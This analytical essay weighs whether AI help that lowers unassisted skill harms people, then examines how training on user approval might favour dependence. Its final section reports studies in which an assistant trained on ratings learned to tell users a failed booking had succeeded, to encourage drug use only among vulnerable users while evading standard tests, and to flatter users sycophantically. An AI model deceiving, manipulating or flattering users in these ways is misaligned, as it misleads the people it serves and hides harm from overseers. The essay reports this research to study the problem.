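The result also depends on the assumed timing of the decline. The main model assumes that AI's effect grew steadily each quarter, and gives P = 0.037. If the effect instead arrived all at once, the estimated fall in the odds is 18%, with an interval that just includes no change. The two models fit the data about equally well. Steady growth is more plausible because students took time to adopt ChatGPT, but the evidence for a decline is too weak to hold under every reasonable model.

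This is another difference-in-differences estimate, so it assumes parallel trends, meaning that the gap between word problems and graph problems would have stayed the same without ChatGPT. Rismanchian and colleagues found no significant drift in the supervised answers before ChatGPT, but those answers begin only in the third quarter of 2020, and a slow trend could easily go undetected in a little over two years of sparse data. They also report four checks using false start dates of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The first two dates fall before the data begin, so those two checks can only repeat the test for a straight-line trend. The years before ChatGPT also overlap with the pandemic, which may have affected students' reading differently from their ability to use a graph.

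Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the opposite changes in supervised and unsupervised test scores rule out explanations that don't involve AI. The argument works well for the unsupervised scores, which probably rose because students used AI during the test, but less well for the supervised scores. Suppose that students had become worse readers after the pandemic and that many also cheated with ChatGPT on unsupervised tests. Supervised scores on word problems would fall and unsupervised scores would rise, as they did, even if studying with AI had harmed nobody's learning. Showing why the supervised scores fell therefore requires separate evidence.

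The mix of colleges that supervise tests, or of students who take them, may also have changed. If colleges responded to cheating by supervising more of their weaker students, and those students found word problems especially hard, supervised scores on word problems would fall relative to graph problems even if AI had done no harm. The reverse change would hide some of the harm. The comparison also assumes that AI did not affect students' skill with graphs. If students used the time they saved on word problems to practise graphs, the relative fall would overstate the harm to their skill with word problems. If they also used AI on graphs, the relative fall could understate it.

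The researchers did not observe who used AI, and their study-time records and placement tests come from different groups of students. They acknowledge that they can't show that the students who rushed through their practice were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there. Fan treats the study as observational evidence and holds that no research yet supports a claim about AI's effect on the skills of whole populations.

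Even if AI did cause the fall, it may have done so without making students forget anything they had practised. The platform uses students' earlier answers to decide what to teach. A student who used a chatbot on the first, unsupervised test could get credit for topics she had never learned, and the platform would then give her less practice on those topics before the supervised test.

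## Whether a lower unassisted score counts against the benefit

Suppose that the answer-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial really did cost its users five points on the exam. That alone doesn't show that it was bad for them. A taxi leaves its passengers less fit than walking would have, and few people count that against taxis. To conclude from a lower unassisted score that the help did someone more harm than good, and that their approval doesn't settle the matter, we need four premises:

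1. A person's later abilities are part of how much the help benefited them.
2. The unassisted test measures an ability that they will need or value.
3. What they gained from the help does not outweigh the loss.
4. They did not knowingly accept the trade.

If later abilities count and the test measures one that matters, the lower score is a loss. Whether the person is worse off overall depends on what they got in return. It also matters whether they accepted the loss knowingly. Adults are normally free to give up some skill to save time, and someone who knowingly does so has already taken the loss into account in approving of the help.

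### Judging help by what it was for

One objection to counting later abilities is that help should be judged by what the person wanted it for. Someone who asks a chatbot to fill in a customs form wants the parcel to arrive. If we fault the chatbot because she didn't learn about customs forms, we should also fault accountants and plumbers whose clients don't learn to do the work themselves.

But something's purpose doesn't limit which of its consequences count. A headache pill is worse if it damages the stomach, even though nobody takes it for their stomach. A plumber's customers lose nothing because they couldn't fix a boiler before and wouldn't have spent the afternoon learning how. But a plumber who did all of an apprentice's work would be doing the apprentice a disservice.

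How far the premise extends depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. If a good life means getting what one wants, being good at fractions matters only to someone who wants that skill or something that requires it. If knowledge is good in itself, a person who forgets fractions has lost something even if she never misses it. Both views imply that a nursing student who will have to calculate doses next year is worse off for not having learned how. The premise is therefore hard to reject outright, and most of the disagreement is about which abilities people will need.

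### The calculator precedent

Almost everyone now carries a calculator in their phone, though teachers used to tell students that they wouldn't always have one with them. If AI becomes as widely available, an exam without it will measure a skill that few people use. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for medicine, arguing that calculators let mathematicians concentrate on harder problems and that AI will do the same for doctors.

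*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 reports on school students. Students scored much higher when they could use a calculator during the test. On tests without calculators, average students who had used them alongside ordinary lessons generally did somewhat better than students who had not, except in fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills.

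*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies, and a version published in 2003 combined 54. In the 2003 version, calculators improved both calculation and problem solving when students could also use them on the test. When students couldn't, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hinder the development of either skill. Ellington called for more research on how much students retained after the lessons ended.

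People often cite calculators to show that losing a skill can be worth it. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes an essay in The Atlantic, according to which calculators "did a number on mental arithmetic" but enabled more people to do mathematics. The essay may be right about mental arithmetic, but the meta-analyses can't support its larger point. Students who used calculators mostly kept their pencil-and-paper skills, so these studies provide little evidence about whether losing those skills would have mattered. They are better evidence that a tool need not weaken a skill if teachers keep teaching it.

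A calculator also leaves more of the work to the student than GPT-5 does. Someone who reads that a tank is three-quarters full and loses a third of its water has to decide what to multiply before a calculator can help, whereas GPT-5 can answer the question as written. The calculator studies show that a deficit isn't inevitable, but they are a poor guide to what happens when students hand over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

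### Otto's notebook

A more radical objection is that the test measures the wrong thing. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They hold that a process outside the head should count as thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head.

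"The Extended Mind" argues that the notebook Otto relies on to remember things is part of his memory. If this is right, testing people without the AI they usually work with is like taking away Otto's notebook and reporting that he has a bad memory. The report would be true of his brain, but it would poorly predict whether he can find the museum he wants to visit when he has his notebook. By the same reasoning, we should test a programmer with her AI assistant, since she will be working with it.

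Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of their user's mind. Otto always has his notebook, can consult it easily and trusts its contents automatically. He also accepted the entries as true when he wrote them, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. A chatbot on a phone may be nearly as available as the notebook, but it generates new answers that the user has never checked. Trusting those answers automatically is a good policy only if they are reliable, and the chatbot gave the Turkish students wrong answers about half the time.

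A tool is also easier to lose than a memory. Clark and Chalmers reply that people lose the use of their brains too, when they are asleep, drunk or injured, and that it is enough if a resource is generally there when it is needed. This seems right, but whether a tool is generally there depends on the user's life. A student who must sit a supervised exam won't have the chatbot on the occasion that matters most to her, while a novelist who dictates to software every day may never have to work without it. The extended-mind argument is a good reason to ask how often someone will have the tool, but not to assume that they always will.

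### Skills held in reserve

Some people need a skill mainly for the rare occasions when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described operators in industrial plants who monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave people with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

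Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. Monitoring doesn't keep them ready either, because people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

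She also noticed that the first people to supervise automatic systems had previously run the processes by hand. The systems depended on skills that later operators would never have had a chance to learn. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI might see no problem for twenty years, because its senior doctors had trained without AI, and then find that none of its remaining doctors could work without it.

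Some unused skills deteriorate more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and asked what they were thinking about as they flew. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still fly by hand reasonably well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as deciding which navigational step came next. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse on such tasks.

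The study included only 16 pilots and can't show that mind-wandering caused the problems. But it suggests that someone can supervise a machine for years without losing a skill if they keep thinking through the task as the machine does it. It also suggests that the skills most at risk are those a chatbot is most likely to replace, such as deciding what to do next.

Oettl and colleagues argue that doctors need to worry about deskilling only once a medical task is fully automated, which they think is a long way off. Bainbridge's argument implies nearly the opposite, that doctors need the skill during the long period when AI does most of the work but they sometimes have to take over. Nobody would need the skill if a machine could do the whole task without ever failing.

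Doctors can lose access to an AI tool for ordinary reasons. The Week quotes The New York Times on doctors who get used to a tool and then move to an employer that doesn't have it. At Stanford, the endoscopy unit where Zhou works tried an AI system for three months, saw no significant improvement in adenoma detection and did not keep it, so the doctors there went back to working without AI.

### Skill needed to check the AI

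A person may need the skill even when the AI is available, because someone has to notice its mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of cases right, and its user corrects 60% of its errors and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Together they get 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 96% right. If the user loses skill and corrects only 20% of the errors, they get 92% right, which is twice as many mistakes. With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, the same loss of skill takes them from 99.6% to 99.2%, which also doubles the mistakes but adds only 4 per 1,000 cases instead of 40.

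In this example, the loss that a withdrawal test detects also lowers assisted performance, so it matters even if only the performance of the person and the tool together should count. Someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's whole argument would still prefer a partnership in which the human could spot errors.

The objection is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A student who can't work out which line through (−2, 3) is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 can still confirm that the chatbot's answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, goes through the point by substituting the coordinates to get −4 − 9 + 13 = 0. An unassisted test that requires her to produce the answer would underestimate how well she can check one.

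Checking isn't always that easy. If the chatbot had given her a line through the right point but with the wrong slope, substituting the point would not have revealed the error. If a doctor and the AI both miss a polyp, the screen shows nothing for the doctor to check. Bainbridge similarly argues that when a computer is brought in because it makes better or faster decisions than people, an operator can't follow those decisions closely enough to verify them as they happen. Oettl and colleagues themselves expect doctors to spend more time validating AI, which they say requires deep medical knowledge. Their argument that AI will free doctors from routine work therefore depends on doctors keeping much of the knowledge they have traditionally gained from that work.

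An AI system's undetected errors can also affect more patients than a single doctor's. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, puts the case for AI as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but adds that a biased and unsupervised system could make mistakes on a massive scale.

### A break-even rule

Even if someone needs the ability, the help may benefit them more than the weaker ability harms them. If AI helps doctors find many more adenomas, patients could be better off even though the doctors become worse at finding them without it. The Atlantic's essay calls the use of AI "plainly beneficial" even if individual clinicians became slightly less sharp.

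The result depends on how often the AI is on. Let u₀ be the original detection rate, u₁ the later rate without AI, s the rate with AI, and a the share of cases in which doctors use it. The average rate after AI arrives is a·s + (1 − a)·u₁, and patients benefit on average if this exceeds the original rate:

a·s + (1 − a)·u₁ > u₀.

As long as s is greater than u₁, subtracting u₁ from both sides and dividing by s − u₁ gives

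a > (u₀ − u₁) / (s − u₁).

The top of the fraction is the drop in doctors' unassisted performance, and the bottom is how much better they now do with AI than without it.

In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues reported unassisted detection rates of 28.4% before AI and 22.4% afterwards. They also cite a figure from 20 randomized trials, in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. Zhou cites a larger review of 44 trials with nearly the same gain, from 36.7% to 44.7%. Adding 8.1 to 28.4 gives an assisted rate of 36.5%, and so

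a > (28.4 − 22.4) / (36.5 − 22.4) = 6.0 / 14.1 ≈ 43%.

If doctors used AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies, patients would be better off on average even though the doctors had become worse at working alone. The four centres in the study used it in 734 of the 1,382 later examinations, or 53%, so their patients should have been slightly better off, with an overall detection rate of about 29.9%.

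Doctors in those centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when they used AI (186 of 734), compared with 28.4% before AI arrived. At that rate, even using AI for every patient would not have brought detection back to its earlier level. Their actual overall rate after AI arrived was 24.0%.

The required share depends heavily on the assumed assisted rate. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a trial at four centres with Danish endoscopists, with a rate of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports a much smaller gain across 17,604 colonoscopies, from 27.3% without AI to 29.5% with it. The table adds each gain to the original Polish rate.

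| Where the assisted rate comes from | Assisted rate | Share of cases that must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Danish endoscopists' gain (12.5 points) | 40.9% | 32% |
| Pooled trials' gain (8.1 points) | 36.5% | 43% |
| Gain in the 17,604 colonoscopies (2.2 points) | 30.6% | 73% |
| Rate observed in the Polish centres | 25.3% | No share is enough |

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The interval for the Polish decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If we keep the pooled trials' assisted rate, the required share ranges from about 16% to 56% across that interval.

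The required share would also rise if, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, the doctors in the randomized trials had already become worse at working alone. The gain of 8.1 points would then have started from their lowered rate. For the Polish doctors, that would mean an assisted rate of 22.4 + 8.1 = 30.5%, and a required share of 6.0/8.1, or 74%.

The comparison in the last row of the table is no more reliable than the others, because the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma with AI were 0.80 times the odds before AI was introduced, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02. The data therefore don't clearly show that the detection rate with AI was lower than the original rate.

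### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts every adenoma equally, but a large one is more dangerous than a tiny one. In the 17,604 colonoscopies, the additional adenomas found with AI were mostly very small, and detection of advanced adenomas did not improve (5.6% with AI and 5.7% without). Results were slightly better in a review of 22 trials that Zhou cites, where endoscopists found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without. We don't know whether the additional detection prevents deaths, and in 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI in colonoscopy because the evidence on cancer and mortality was so uncertain.

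The rule also treats assisted and unassisted cases as equally important. That may be reasonable if a calendar determines when the AI is on. It isn't reasonable for a pilot, who will need her reserve skills most in an emergency. If each unassisted case matters w times as much as an assisted one, the condition becomes

a(s − u₀) > w(1 − a)(u₀ − u₁).

With w = 1, this is the original rule. With the pooled trials' gain, raising w to 10 increases the required share from 43% to 88%.

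The average can improve even if some patients are worse off. If the same doctors work at one clinic with AI and another without it, patients at the first benefit from the AI, while patients at the second are harmed by the doctors' loss of unassisted skill. The rule also assumes fixed rates, although unassisted skill might keep declining or recover with practice. If doctors need that skill to catch the AI's mistakes, the assisted rate will fall too. The rule counts only detection, so it leaves out the price of the system, false alarms and the time they take, and anything else doctors or patients care about.

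### Accepting the trade

An adult who knows all this may still choose the help. Many drivers know that following a satnav keeps them from learning the roads, and they use it anyway. If a programmer would rather finish work at five than master a library she dislikes, her lower quiz score results from her own priorities, and it would be patronising to treat it as evidence that she has been misled.

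But people can't knowingly accept a trade without some idea of what they are giving up. The Turkish students whose chatbot gave answers did worse on the exam but didn't rate their learning significantly lower. In the Middlebury trial, students who hadn't been allowed AI thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their scores, about six times the estimated effect. The Polish endoscopists could hardly have known either. Fortune reporter Rogelberg (2025) writes that even Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, found the results surprising. The endoscopists also had little choice, since the AI came on automatically on certain days.

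Yuichi Mori, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that anyone who works with AI ought to know that their skills may suffer. Such a warning would help, but it is vague. A student could make a better decision if she knew that people like her had lost five points out of 100 on an exam, and that the loss had appeared the same day.

Accepting a loss of skill also doesn't cancel it. The programmer who leaves at five still knows less about the library, and if her employer later asks her to fix it without help, she will be less able to do so than a colleague who learned it. Her choice changes only who can object to the loss. And people can accept such a loss only for themselves. An endoscopist who would happily trade some skill for easier days can't accept the missed adenomas on behalf of her patients.

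### A child, a form and a surgeon

A lower unassisted score counts against the help most clearly when a child is learning fractions. She does the worksheet only to learn, and her answers have almost no use once the teacher has marked them. She will need fractions for algebra, and later for probability, so a small gap may grow. At nine, she can't be expected to judge whether easier homework now justifies more difficulty in secondary school.

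The break-even rule needs care when applied to schoolwork because it counts correct practice answers as a benefit. In the Turkish trial, the answer-giving chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points and lowered exam scores by 5.4. If every correct answer is equally valuable, then by this rule the chatbot is a net benefit once students have it for more than 5.4/(13.7 + 5.4), or 28%, of their future problems. But nobody needed the practice answers, and unless they have some value in themselves, there is no gain to offset the lower exam scores.

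At the other extreme is the adult who wants one customs form filled in, for whom nearly all the value is in the finished form. She probably wouldn't have studied the rules on her own, so she has missed little learning by getting help, and she may never see the form again. Even if she completely failed an unassisted test on customs forms, the help would have been just as useful to her. This changes if she starts a business that sends parcels abroad every week, because she might then want to understand what she is signing.

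A surgeon who plans operations with AI has strong reasons both to use its plans and to maintain her own skill. Oettl and colleagues say that such planning may make operations more precise and shorter, though they want more research on long-term patient outcomes. If the AI's plan is better, a surgeon who refuses it to protect her own skill gives her current patient worse care. But if she opens a knee and finds that the plan doesn't fit, she has to decide what to do while the patient is on the table. The most useful unassisted test would cover that sort of problem, and a lower score on drawing up routine plans by hand might not matter much.

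Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them use a simulator where that wasn't possible. A surgeon could do the same by planning some operations herself before looking at the AI's version. Her patients would still get the better plan, and she would find out whether she could have managed without the AI.

### New York City's moratorium

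On 2 September 2026, New York City barred students in eighth grade and below from using generative AI at school for the 2026–27 school year. The moratorium, announced in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), starts at 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of those in the city's public schools. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, and there are exceptions for students with disabilities who need assistive technology, students learning English and some career programmes.

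The city's stated reason is close to the argument from later abilities. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need teachers and human connection, and need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, was more explicit. He described children getting hard problems wrong and trying again, and said, "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Mamdani also gave reasons unrelated to skill, including students' privacy and the profit motives of AI companies.

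The city treats older students differently. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which is too dangerous for a six-year-old but which a 16-year-old should learn to use. Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in supervised pilots of five AI tools. One of them, Edia, coaches students through mathematics step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. Its coaching is limited to 20 minutes a week. The city says it chose the pilots partly because they keep students as the "primary thinker" in the classroom.

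Most of the evidence of harm comes from students older than those the moratorium covers. The Turkish students were in ninth to eleventh grade. Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell much less in middle school than in high school, and they detected no fall among ten-year-olds. That may only be because younger children weren't using chatbots much. Mamdani relied more on the lack of evidence of benefit, saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI helps elementary and middle-school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit.

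The case for starting with young children therefore rests mostly on their situation. They are learning skills on which later ones depend, their classwork has little value apart from what they learn from it, and they can't knowingly accept the trade. The calculator studies offer slight support, since Hembree and Dessart found a problem in fourth grade. But the same studies give reason to doubt that a ban is necessary, because calculators used alongside ordinary teaching did no detectable harm in other grades.

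Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity, objects that the moratorium will hurt poorer children, because children from better-off families will learn to use AI anyway. He told Education Week (*New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*, 2026) that it felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". If children will need to be able to work with AI, a moratorium does harm of the same kind it is meant to prevent. A year's delay seems unlikely to matter much to a seven-year-old, since the tools will have changed by the time she looks for a job. It could matter more to a 13-year-old, especially if the city renews the policy.

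The moratorium also applies only at school. Children can still have a chatbot do their homework at home, so the policy may change where they use AI more than how much they struggle with hard problems. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will assess the policy during the year and publish recommendations. The coalition will have trouble measuring the effect on learning because the moratorium began in every school at once, just as AI was introduced in all the Polish clinics at once. If the city had started with a randomly chosen half of its schools and given all students the same tests without AI in the spring, it could have found out whether the moratorium left the younger ones better off.

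## How training on approval could favour dependence

A school can keep chatbots out of its classrooms, but it can't decide how a chatbot responds to a child who opens one at home. That depends largely on how the developer trained it. Liu and colleagues call current AI assistants "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators", optimised to give instant and complete responses. Their experiments show what can happen to people who get such help, but not whether training on users' approval is the reason assistants offer it. The argument that it is has five parts:

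1. People who get finished answers can later do less alone than people who get hints.
2. People rate help before they find out how it has affected their skills.
3. They rate answers above hints.
4. Training makes an assistant do more of whatever people rate highly.
5. Later ratings don't correct the mistake.

If all five are true, a developer who trains on ratings will make users more dependent without intending to.

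Withdrawal tests mainly support the claim that answers leave people less able than hints do. The best evidence is the Turkish trial, although its answer-giving chatbot was also often wrong. The trial also gives some support to the claim about timing, since the students who got answers didn't seem to notice the harm even after the exam. But withdrawal tests have so far used assistants that had already been trained, so they can't show how training on ratings changes an assistant or whether later ratings would undo the change.

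### Answers worth 8, hints worth 6

Suppose a student asks for help with her homework. A finished answer is worth 8 to her now but loses her 3 later, when she can't do a similar problem in an exam. A hint is worth 6 now and another 2 later.

| | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Hint | 6 | +2 | 8 |

The hint is better overall, by 8 to 5, but a rating based only on the present favours the answer, by 8 to 6. If the student gives later effects a weight w, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them fully, she rates the answer 8 − 3w and the hint 6 + 2w. The hint gets the higher rating when

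6 + 2w > 8 − 3w, or w > 0.4.

She therefore must take more than two-fifths of the effect into account, but she doesn't need to foresee all of it. The threshold is the answer's immediate advantage divided by the hint's later advantage, or 2/5. If the developer made hints less tedious, raising their immediate value to 7, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

Training can turn a moderate preference into a nearly fixed habit. If we use these values as the reward model's scores, raters who ignore later effects choose the answer with probability σ(r_A − r_B) = σ(2) ≈ 88%. The standard method uses a penalty of strength β to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour. Under this method, ideal training multiplies the odds of giving an answer instead of a hint by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 0.5, an assistant that originally gave answers half the time would give them 98% of the time. The average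 immediate value would rise from 7 to almost 8, so a developer who looked only at ratings would think the assistant had improved, even though the average total value would fall from 6.5 to about 5.1.

The same training would favour hints if raters gave later effects a weight of 0.5. Training on approval therefore favours answers only if raters prefer them to hints, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

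### Whether people prefer answers

In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 61% of those with access to the AI said they mainly asked it for answers. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 chatbot responses to 203 students in a university AI course by how directly they helped with the task. More than 95% gave the most direct kinds of help, explaining or solving the problem. This might reflect the chatbots' training, or the students might have asked for that kind of help. The level of help added little to predictions of the students' later exam results, but so few responses offered less help that the study could easily have missed a benefit from hints.

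Students who ask for an answer also don't necessarily rate it above a hint. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a Socratic tutor that stepped in after each error and guided the student towards the correct response. Students reported more interest and less frustration, and felt that learning demanded less of them, even though the tutoring took extra time and the researchers had expected them to find it a burden. The Turkish students also seem to have valued the hint-giving chatbot at least as much as the other one. The argument depends on people preferring answers to hints, and students who know they are practising may not.

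Ratings can also reward explanations that do little for learning. Participants in *Turning Errors into Successes* rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than just seeing it, but the explanations did not reliably improve their learning. Training an assistant on those ratings might make it explain more without helping people learn more. In another experiment, *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), most learners who received AI feedback found it helpful, and they seem to have gained slightly from it. However, the researchers acknowledge that some learners may have used AI to write their answers on the final test.

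### Thumbs-up in real conversations

The largest study of real ratings, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about personal advice and beliefs. The researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users by leading them to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users seemed to send them word for word.

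The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

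Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of problem. The thumbs-up rate was still above average when there were signs that users had actually come to believe something false, but it was well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, often expressing regret.

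This pattern fits the claim about timing. People seem to penalise harm when they notice it before giving a rating, but a student who rates the help before her exam can't yet know whether it harmed her performance.

However, the researchers didn't assign these users to different kinds of response. People who want confirmation of their beliefs may give more thumbs-up whatever the assistant does, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful response. The share of rated conversations with these problems rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether changes in the models caused this, because the users giving feedback might have changed too.

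Another part of the study tested a reward model directly. The researchers prepared 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering responses, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best from progressively larger samples. If the reward model favoured disempowering responses, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew, but the rate hardly changed.

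The reward model did not reproduce the preference in the users' ratings, perhaps because its training had covered honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. This result counts against a simple version of the argument, in which developers reward whatever users give a thumbs-up. But the reward model didn't discourage the responses users preferred either, and the AI that classified those responses was inconsistent enough to obscure a modest effect.

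### Agreement and return visits

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned people to different responses in three experiments with 2,405 participants. They were studying sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

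People who talked to the agreeing version were about one point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the difference between the versions caused both the higher ratings and the lower willingness to repair the relationship. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those who had received agreeing responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

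People didn't seem to notice the bias. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants described the agreeing version as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

The ratings are hard to apply to tutoring, though, because the critical version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and there was no neutral version. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of being condemned, and a hint about common denominators is unlikely to provoke the same reaction.

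The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and the intention to return, which Cheng and colleagues measured, rather than to being unable to manage alone. They could have tested whether participants had become worse at handling conflicts by asking them to think through a second one without the assistant.

Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has probably already made assistants more sycophantic. They found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. But they didn't compare models before and after training on ratings, and models may also have learned this tendency from their training text. To test the effect of training on ratings, researchers need to train a model.

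### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant on ratings from simulated users. They explain that developers might want to train on thumbs-up ratings because users provide them for free and satisfied users may use the product more. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its responses. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant towards the responses with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then ran new conversations with the updated assistant.

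In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

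In a setting that resembled therapy, some simulated users gave good ratings to an assistant that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

These experiments are good evidence that training can strengthen whatever behaviour earns high ratings, even behaviour that conflicts with a model's earlier safety training. They don't show how often real people's ratings reward harmful behaviour, because the researchers chose settings where they expected problems and no real users took part. The models are also old and small by current standards, though the results were similar for several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

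The 2% result suggests how training on ratings could affect students unequally. An assistant might learn to recognise from students' messages which of them will rate a finished answer highly, and give those students answers while giving their classmates hints. On average, its mix of answers and hints would seem reasonable, but the students who most wanted to avoid practice would get the least practice. Ordinary tests might not detect this. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the harmful assistants often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

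None of these three studies measured loss of skill at a task. Williams and colleagues did not study human users, and Cheng and colleagues measured people's judgements and intentions. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave most skill loss out of their definition of disempowerment. In their view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered unless she needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values.

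### Whether later ratings correct the error

A student who fails her exam on Friday might judge chatbots more harshly afterwards, but if she gives a thumbs-down that evening, it applies to that evening's conversation, which may have been good. To learn from the exam, the developer would have to link the result to the help she got on Monday. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of a conversation, a very short time compared with a school term, and found it too unstable to be useful.

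Her later ratings could make the problem worse, because the less she has learned, the more she will prefer finished answers to hints. Suppose that after a month of finished answers she has fallen behind and can barely follow a hint, so that it is worth only 4 to her now instead of 6. If nothing else has changed, the hint gets the higher rating only when w > (8 − 4)/5 = 0.8, twice the original threshold.

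Developers also respond to things other than ratings. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot "dangerously" sycophantic, according to the headline of a BBC report that Cheng and colleagues cite. But users can see excessive flattery in a single response. They have no reason to complain about a correct solution to a fractions problem, even if getting many such solutions leaves them unable to do fractions.

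### Paid raters and written rules

Many of the people whose ratings shape an assistant are paid raters rather than users. They have no homework due, so they have less reason than a student to prefer a quick answer, and the developer can tell them to consider what a student would learn. The assistant also usually has no information about individual raters, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can't learn to exploit their particular weaknesses.

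But a rater who wants to reward good teaching doesn't see the student's exam either, so she has to guess which response will teach well. Even an expert may guess wrong. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, some AI tutors whose lesson plans expert tutors ranked low still taught students about as much as human tutors did.

Developers also train assistants on material based on written rules. Sharma and colleagues mention OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, but add that human feedback still plays a central role. In the worked example, a rule that added more than 2 points to the reward for hints would outweigh the raters' preference for answers, even if the raters ignored later effects completely. The example doesn't show whether current rules do this for students, and a rule has to compete with everything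 else the developer rewards.

Sharma and McCain, who were both at Anthropic when they published their paper, also warn that training on short-term satisfaction may unintentionally favour behaviour that undermines people in the long term. They recommend learning from long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users from time to time. Their recommendations don't commit Anthropic to changing how it trains Claude.

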